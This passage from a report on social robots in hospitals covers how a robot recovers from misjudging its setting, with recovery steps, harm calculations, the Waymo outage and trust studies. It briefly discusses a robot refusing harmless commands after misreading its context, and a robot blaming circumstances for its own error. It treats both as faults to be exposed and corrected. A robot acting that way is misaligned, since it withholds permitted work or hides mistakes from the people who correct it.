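2. Behave in a way that is acceptable in every setting it might be in.
3. Estimate the context again, if necessary by asking a person.
4. Rebuild the active norm set from the new estimate.
5. Recheck the rest of its plan against the new norms.
6. Repair the harm it has done.
7. Correct its stored norms, if they contributed to the mistake.

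This order follows from how the steps depend on each other, not from an experiment. A robot that acts before it knows the setting might apologize loudly beside a sleeping patient or change the norms for the wrong room.

### Pausing without getting in the way

Stopping gives a robot time to reassess its setting, but it is not always safe. Suppose a robot is passing through a doorway when a patient's heart stops and a team runs to the room with a cart of equipment. The sudden crowd lowers the robot's confidence in its context, but if it stops in the doorway, the cart can't get past. It should clear the doorway first and then work out the setting. Designers can prepare for this by marking doorways, elevators and junctions as places where the robot must not wait, and by having it choose a place to retreat to before it enters one.

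Hospital staff may tolerate some obstruction. In *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), 40 physicians judged videos of a robot's behavior.

Physicians who rated videos accepted even a robot that stopped in the middle of a crowd or blocked someone's way. But a robot in a video doesn't delay the physicians watching it, so their ratings are weak evidence of what a team with a cart would accept.

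While the robot is unsure which setting it is in, it can look for behavior that suits every likely one. Prohibitions are easy to combine. If the robot could be in either a corridor or a patient's room, it takes no photographs and mentions nobody's health. Prescriptions can clash, as when the corridor calls for a chime and the room calls for quiet, but the robot can often serve the purpose of both. People need the chime less if the robot moves slowly and gives way to everyone.

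Suppose the robot is 60% likely to be in a corridor and 40% likely to be in a patient's room. The penalty is 5 for chiming in a patient's room, 4 for driving silently at full speed in a corridor, and 1 for creeping silently in either place, because of the delay. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for chiming, 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for silence at full speed, and 1 for creeping. Following the combined prohibitions of several settings works for a minute or so, but not for a whole shift, because it leaves the robot little it can do.

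The robot should also give its old estimate less weight. With the filter described earlier, a robot that was 99% sure of the corridor needed six "room" readings in a row to become 90% sure of the room. If it resets the probability to 50% when the visitor says "shh", three readings are enough. However, if the robot really is in the corridor, one wrong reading after the reset raises the probability of "room" to 73%, so it should keep behaving cautiously until the estimate settles.

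### Acts that a robot can't take back

A robot that enters the wrong room can back out, and may do no more than briefly surprise someone. If it tells a visitor a patient's diagnosis, it can't make the visitor forget. Many acts can be only partly undone. For example, a robot can delete a photograph it took in a washroom, but the person who was there still knows that it took one.

This difference helps to decide which acts deserve a fresh context check just before the robot carries them out. Let p be the probability that the robot has the wrong context, d the share of such errors that a check would catch, h the harm of acting in the wrong context, and r the share of that harm that the robot could undo. If a check costs k, it pays when

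p × d × h × (1 − r) > k

The table uses invented numbers, with p at 2%, d at 90% and k at 1.

| Act | Harm (h) | Share the robot can undo (r) | Expected harm a check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a room | 20 | 80% | 0.07 |
| Taking a photograph | 200 | 30% | 2.5 |
| Revealing a diagnosis | 1,000 | 0% | 18 |

Given these numbers, the robot should check before the photograph and the disclosure, but not at every door. It should also check before entering a room where entry itself can do lasting harm, such as an MRI room.

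The check also has to be recent. If visitors arrive at random, once every 20 minutes on average, there is a 5% chance that one has come in since a check made a minute ago. The chance is below 0.2% for a check made two seconds ago. A robot that looked around on entering the room should therefore look again before it names a drug.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such checks. A language model lists the assumptions behind an instruction and the evidence that would confirm them. For example, an order to enter a room and talk to the people inside assumes that they are willing to be disturbed. Wherever an assumption is uncertain, the robot adds a check to its plan, using its own sensors, connected devices or records such as a calendar. Before each action, it compares the assumptions with the evidence again. It reorders the plan if a prerequisite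 is missing and asks for permission if the action would break a norm.

The researchers ran ten scenes five times each, with small variations, and three people who hadn't seen the system's answers decided what it should have done. The full system correctly decided whether to intervene before the first irreversible action in 86% of trials. Without data from connected devices and other external sources, it was right in 72%, and a language model that gathered no evidence was right in 42%.

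A system that reacted only after a failure or a complaint scored 10%, but the comparison is unfair because such a system can hardly intervene in advance. The drop from 86% to 72% is more informative, because it suggests that the robot couldn't see some of the decisive facts. The full system responded correctly to a "Do Not Disturb" sign in all five trials, but in only three when a doctor wanted to continue a treatment and the patient wanted to stop. The test used ten scenes chosen by the system's own developers, so it can't show how often the system would succeed on a ward.

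### Asking a person, and what happens when every robot asks

A person can often tell a robot in seconds something it can't sense, such as whether a patient minds being overheard. Asking helps when the person is likely to know the answer and the answer would change what the robot does.

The robot should ask about the setting as well as the act. If it asks "May I speak up?" and the answer is yes, the answer doesn't establish whether it is in a corridor or with a patient who is hard of hearing. Asking "Is anyone asleep in here?" helps it choose the right norms for the rest of the visit. Malle and colleagues also propose a threshold, such as a deontic force of 0.5, below which a robot would have to consult a supervisor before trading one norm off against another.

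People can give wrong answers, as the remote assistant did about the school bus in Austin, or answer too late. On December 20, 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed. Its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests for confirmation rose sharply. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion. The company paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves.

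The cars therefore had a suitable norm for dark signals, but some held up traffic while waiting for permission to apply it. Waymo doesn't report how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so its account doesn't show how much of the congestion the backlog caused. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

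Asking a person for help fails when there are many robots, because an event that confuses one robot often confuses all of them at the same time. Suppose a hospital has 60 robots and one person who answers their questions, taking 30 seconds for each. In an ordinary hour, 20 robots ask, which takes the person ten minutes. If a fire alarm prompts all 60 to ask at once, the last one gets its answer after half an hour. If the robots wait where they are, they may block the corridors that people need to get out.

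The same event can also cut the robots off from help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. Each robot therefore needs a limit on how long it waits for help and a safe action for when that limit expires, such as moving to the nearest recess.

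One answer can also serve many robots. Waymo responded to the outage by giving its whole fleet more information about regional power failures, so that the cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. A hospital could likewise tell all its robots that the alarm is real and send them the norms for an evacuation. Even then, somebody may need to coordinate the robots' movements. Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Helpers who deal with each car separately may not realize which one has to move first.

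### Rebuilding the norms and rechecking the plan

Once the robot has decided which setting it is in, it should work out the whole norm set again. If a visitor says "shh" and the robot only adds the norm this implies, it will speak softly but might go on chiming. It should keep only the old norms that still apply, including duties that outlast the setting, such as warning people about a spill.

The robot then has to compare the remaining steps of its plan with the new norm set. For example, if it makes a noise to attract attention and then discovers it is in a washroom, it can still cancel the picture it planned to take next.

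If a language model does the planning, a clear reminder helps, but not reliably. In their NormAct tests, Zhao and colleagues found that a specific cue about the norm raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3% for staying out of private rooms, but only from zero to 42.7% for washing used dishes. Cues that spelled out the relevant evidence in the scene led to fewer errors in inferring the norm than another type of cue did (12.2% against 30.4%), but more errors in balancing the norm against the goal (26.4% against 15.8%). A robot may have the right norms after a correction and still produce a plan that breaks them, so it also needs to check the plan against those norms.

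### Refusals that a person can correct

A robot that refuses a harmless command can invite correction by explaining why. The planner of Jackson and colleagues, described at the start, already identifies the conflicting constraints. The robot could express them in a sentence such as "I can't report who is here, because I would have to take a picture and this is a washroom."

If a robot explains a refusal by stating the context, the norm and its plan, a listener can correct any of the three. "This is the study room" corrects the context, "Pictures are fine while the washroom is closed for repairs" corrects the norm, and "Just ask who's there" corrects the plan. If the robot says only "I can't do that", the listener has nothing to correct. Explaining refusals doesn't help with missed norms, which produce no refusal.

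Someone could also lie about the setting to get a robot to take a picture in a washroom. A robot can accept a correction more readily when its next action is easy to undo, and look for other evidence of the setting when it is not.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied which reasons people want from a robot when a command is both wrong and difficult for it, such as throwing hot coffee at someone. They concluded that the robot should consistently mention the norm. They also cite an experiment by Malle and Phillips, in which robots facing moral dilemmas preserved trust by justifying their decisions with norms, but not by giving purely causal explanations. To expose a wrong context label, however, the robot must also name the setting, because "It would be wrong to photograph people here" sounds plausible in almost any room.

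An explanation can also help trust recover. In *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help them. Half saw only the message "I'm busy". The robot explained to the others that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

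| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial loss of trust, but trust had almost fully recovered by the end of the game. A longer questionnaire gives weaker support, since its trust scores fell by nearly the same amount with the explanation (5.79 points) as without it (6.35). The robot also had a good reason to refuse. If a robot refuses because it has misread the setting, its explanation will be wrong, and the main benefit of giving one is that someone can point out the mistake.

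### Apologies and their limits

After a real violation, the robot should first stop the harm, then say what went wrong. By saying "I'm sorry, I thought I was in the corridor," it admits the mistake and explains the cause. But an apology can itself break a norm. If the robot mentions a patient's HIV medication in front of a visitor, then apologizes for it while the visitor is still there, it discloses the information again. It should apologize in private and tell a nurse, who may be able to help in ways the robot can't.

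Research on apologies has produced mixed results. In their review, Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore trust to its original level after repeated violations. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that apologies in which a robot accepts the blame work better than denials, and that a broken promise reduces trust more sharply than simpler repairs do. But Webb and colleagues also describe a navigation study in which blaming outside circumstances worked best. A robot that misjudged its setting shouldn't blame circumstances, even if people forgive that more easily, because that would hide the fault that someone needs to correct.

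Most of these experiments concern errors or refusals in a shared task, not norms that a robot applied in the wrong setting. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) plans another experiment in which people will sort boxes with a simulated robot that makes an error and then offers an ordinary or humorous apology. It has no results yet. Humor would be riskier for a robot that has just misjudged the occasion.

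A robot's expressiveness may also affect how people react to its mistakes. In the scavenger-hunt experiment, norm violations lowered trust in a robot with one arm and no humanlike manner. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied the humanoid robot Pepper in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty men talked to Pepper and made decisions with it, such as choosing an item to take to a desert island, while a hidden operator controlled the robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of them, and said the same things to the others without moving. After two sessions without errors, it began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its choices illogically.

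Trust dropped sharply for both versions, and the robot's influence on people's decisions fell by more than half. The expressive version's errors also produced more activity in brain regions involved in judging other people's intentions. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone often associated with bonding, were linked to lower trust and less influence. The researchers interpret this as wariness toward a partner who has broken a social rule.

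IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports the researchers' conclusion that expressiveness makes a robot more engaging but can also make its errors more damaging. Trust fell sharply for the motionless robot too, so the evidence for the extra damage comes largely from links between brain activity, oxytocin, trust and behavior, some of which were exploratory. The researchers note that all the participants were young men and that they used only one type of robot. They have not yet tested whether an apology would repair the trust.

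The findings suggest that if a robot often misreads its setting, designers should work on its reliability before its charm. The robot could also hold back gestures and jokes while its context estimate is uncertain, though the study didn't test this.

### Correcting the right thing

The last step is to correct the stored knowledge behind the mistake. A robot can refile misfiled observations, and it can also learn from what people tell it if it understands what they are correcting. Malle and colleagues (2020) propose a Norm Learning Game for this purpose. The robot proposes a series of actions for a task, and people from the community where it will work comment on them. The robot can break a prohibition without harming anyone because the game takes place in text or virtual reality. It would rarely see such violations in real life, since most people comply.

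The paper names three mistakes that call for different corrections.

| Mistake | Example of a correction | What the robot should change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | "No, we aren't in the patient room." | Its label for the setting, and the features it associates with that label |
| Incomplete norm set | "You also need the chief physician's permission to pick up pain medication." | The list of norms for that setting, by adding one |
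| Wrong deontic force | "Announcing yourself is more important than going straight in." | The force of the norms, while keeping both |

Confusing a wrong label for the setting with a wrong norm can do lasting damage. Suppose the robot is in the corridor, takes it for a patient's room and whispers. A nurse says, "No, we aren't in the patient room." If the robot takes the "no" to mean that whispering was wrong, it will weaken the norm of quiet for patients' rooms. If that norm starts with a force of 0.8 and each "no" reduces it by a quarter, two corrections bring it down to 0.45. A competing norm of speaking clearly, with a force of 0.5, now outranks it, and the robot wakes patients even when it has labeled their room correctly. Because it never corrected the label, it also keeps mistaking the corridor for a patient's room, so it will hear "no" again and weaken the norm further.

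The first version of the game avoids this confusion because the teacher starts by telling the robot where it is and gives feedback in fixed categories, such as adding a norm or changing its force. Later versions would require the robot to recognize the setting itself and interpret free speech.

Ordinary speech often doesn't show which kind of mistake a robot has made. If someone says "speak normally," the robot may have misidentified the room or may have the wrong norm for it. It could ask, "Is that because this isn't a patient's room?" The robot also needs to learn from both corrections and ratings. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people who could give either tended to correct the robot's action after an error and rate it after a success. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), 89.5% of people who taught a simulated healthcare robot used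 both instruction and evaluation.

Malle and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their model had not yet been fully tested, and later studies by members of the group test parts of it. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), simulated teachers trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid of 50 cells while avoiding prohibited cells. A mix of about 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best balance between reaching the goal and obeying the prohibitions.

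In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (Chi and Malle, 2024), human participants either taught or only supervised a virtual healthcare robot, which went from making many mistakes to almost none over 15 trials. Those who taught it lost less trust after its early mistakes than those who supervised it, even when it learned slowly. The researchers controlled the robot's behavior, so the study measured how teaching affects people's trust, not whether a robot can tell corrections about context from corrections about norms.
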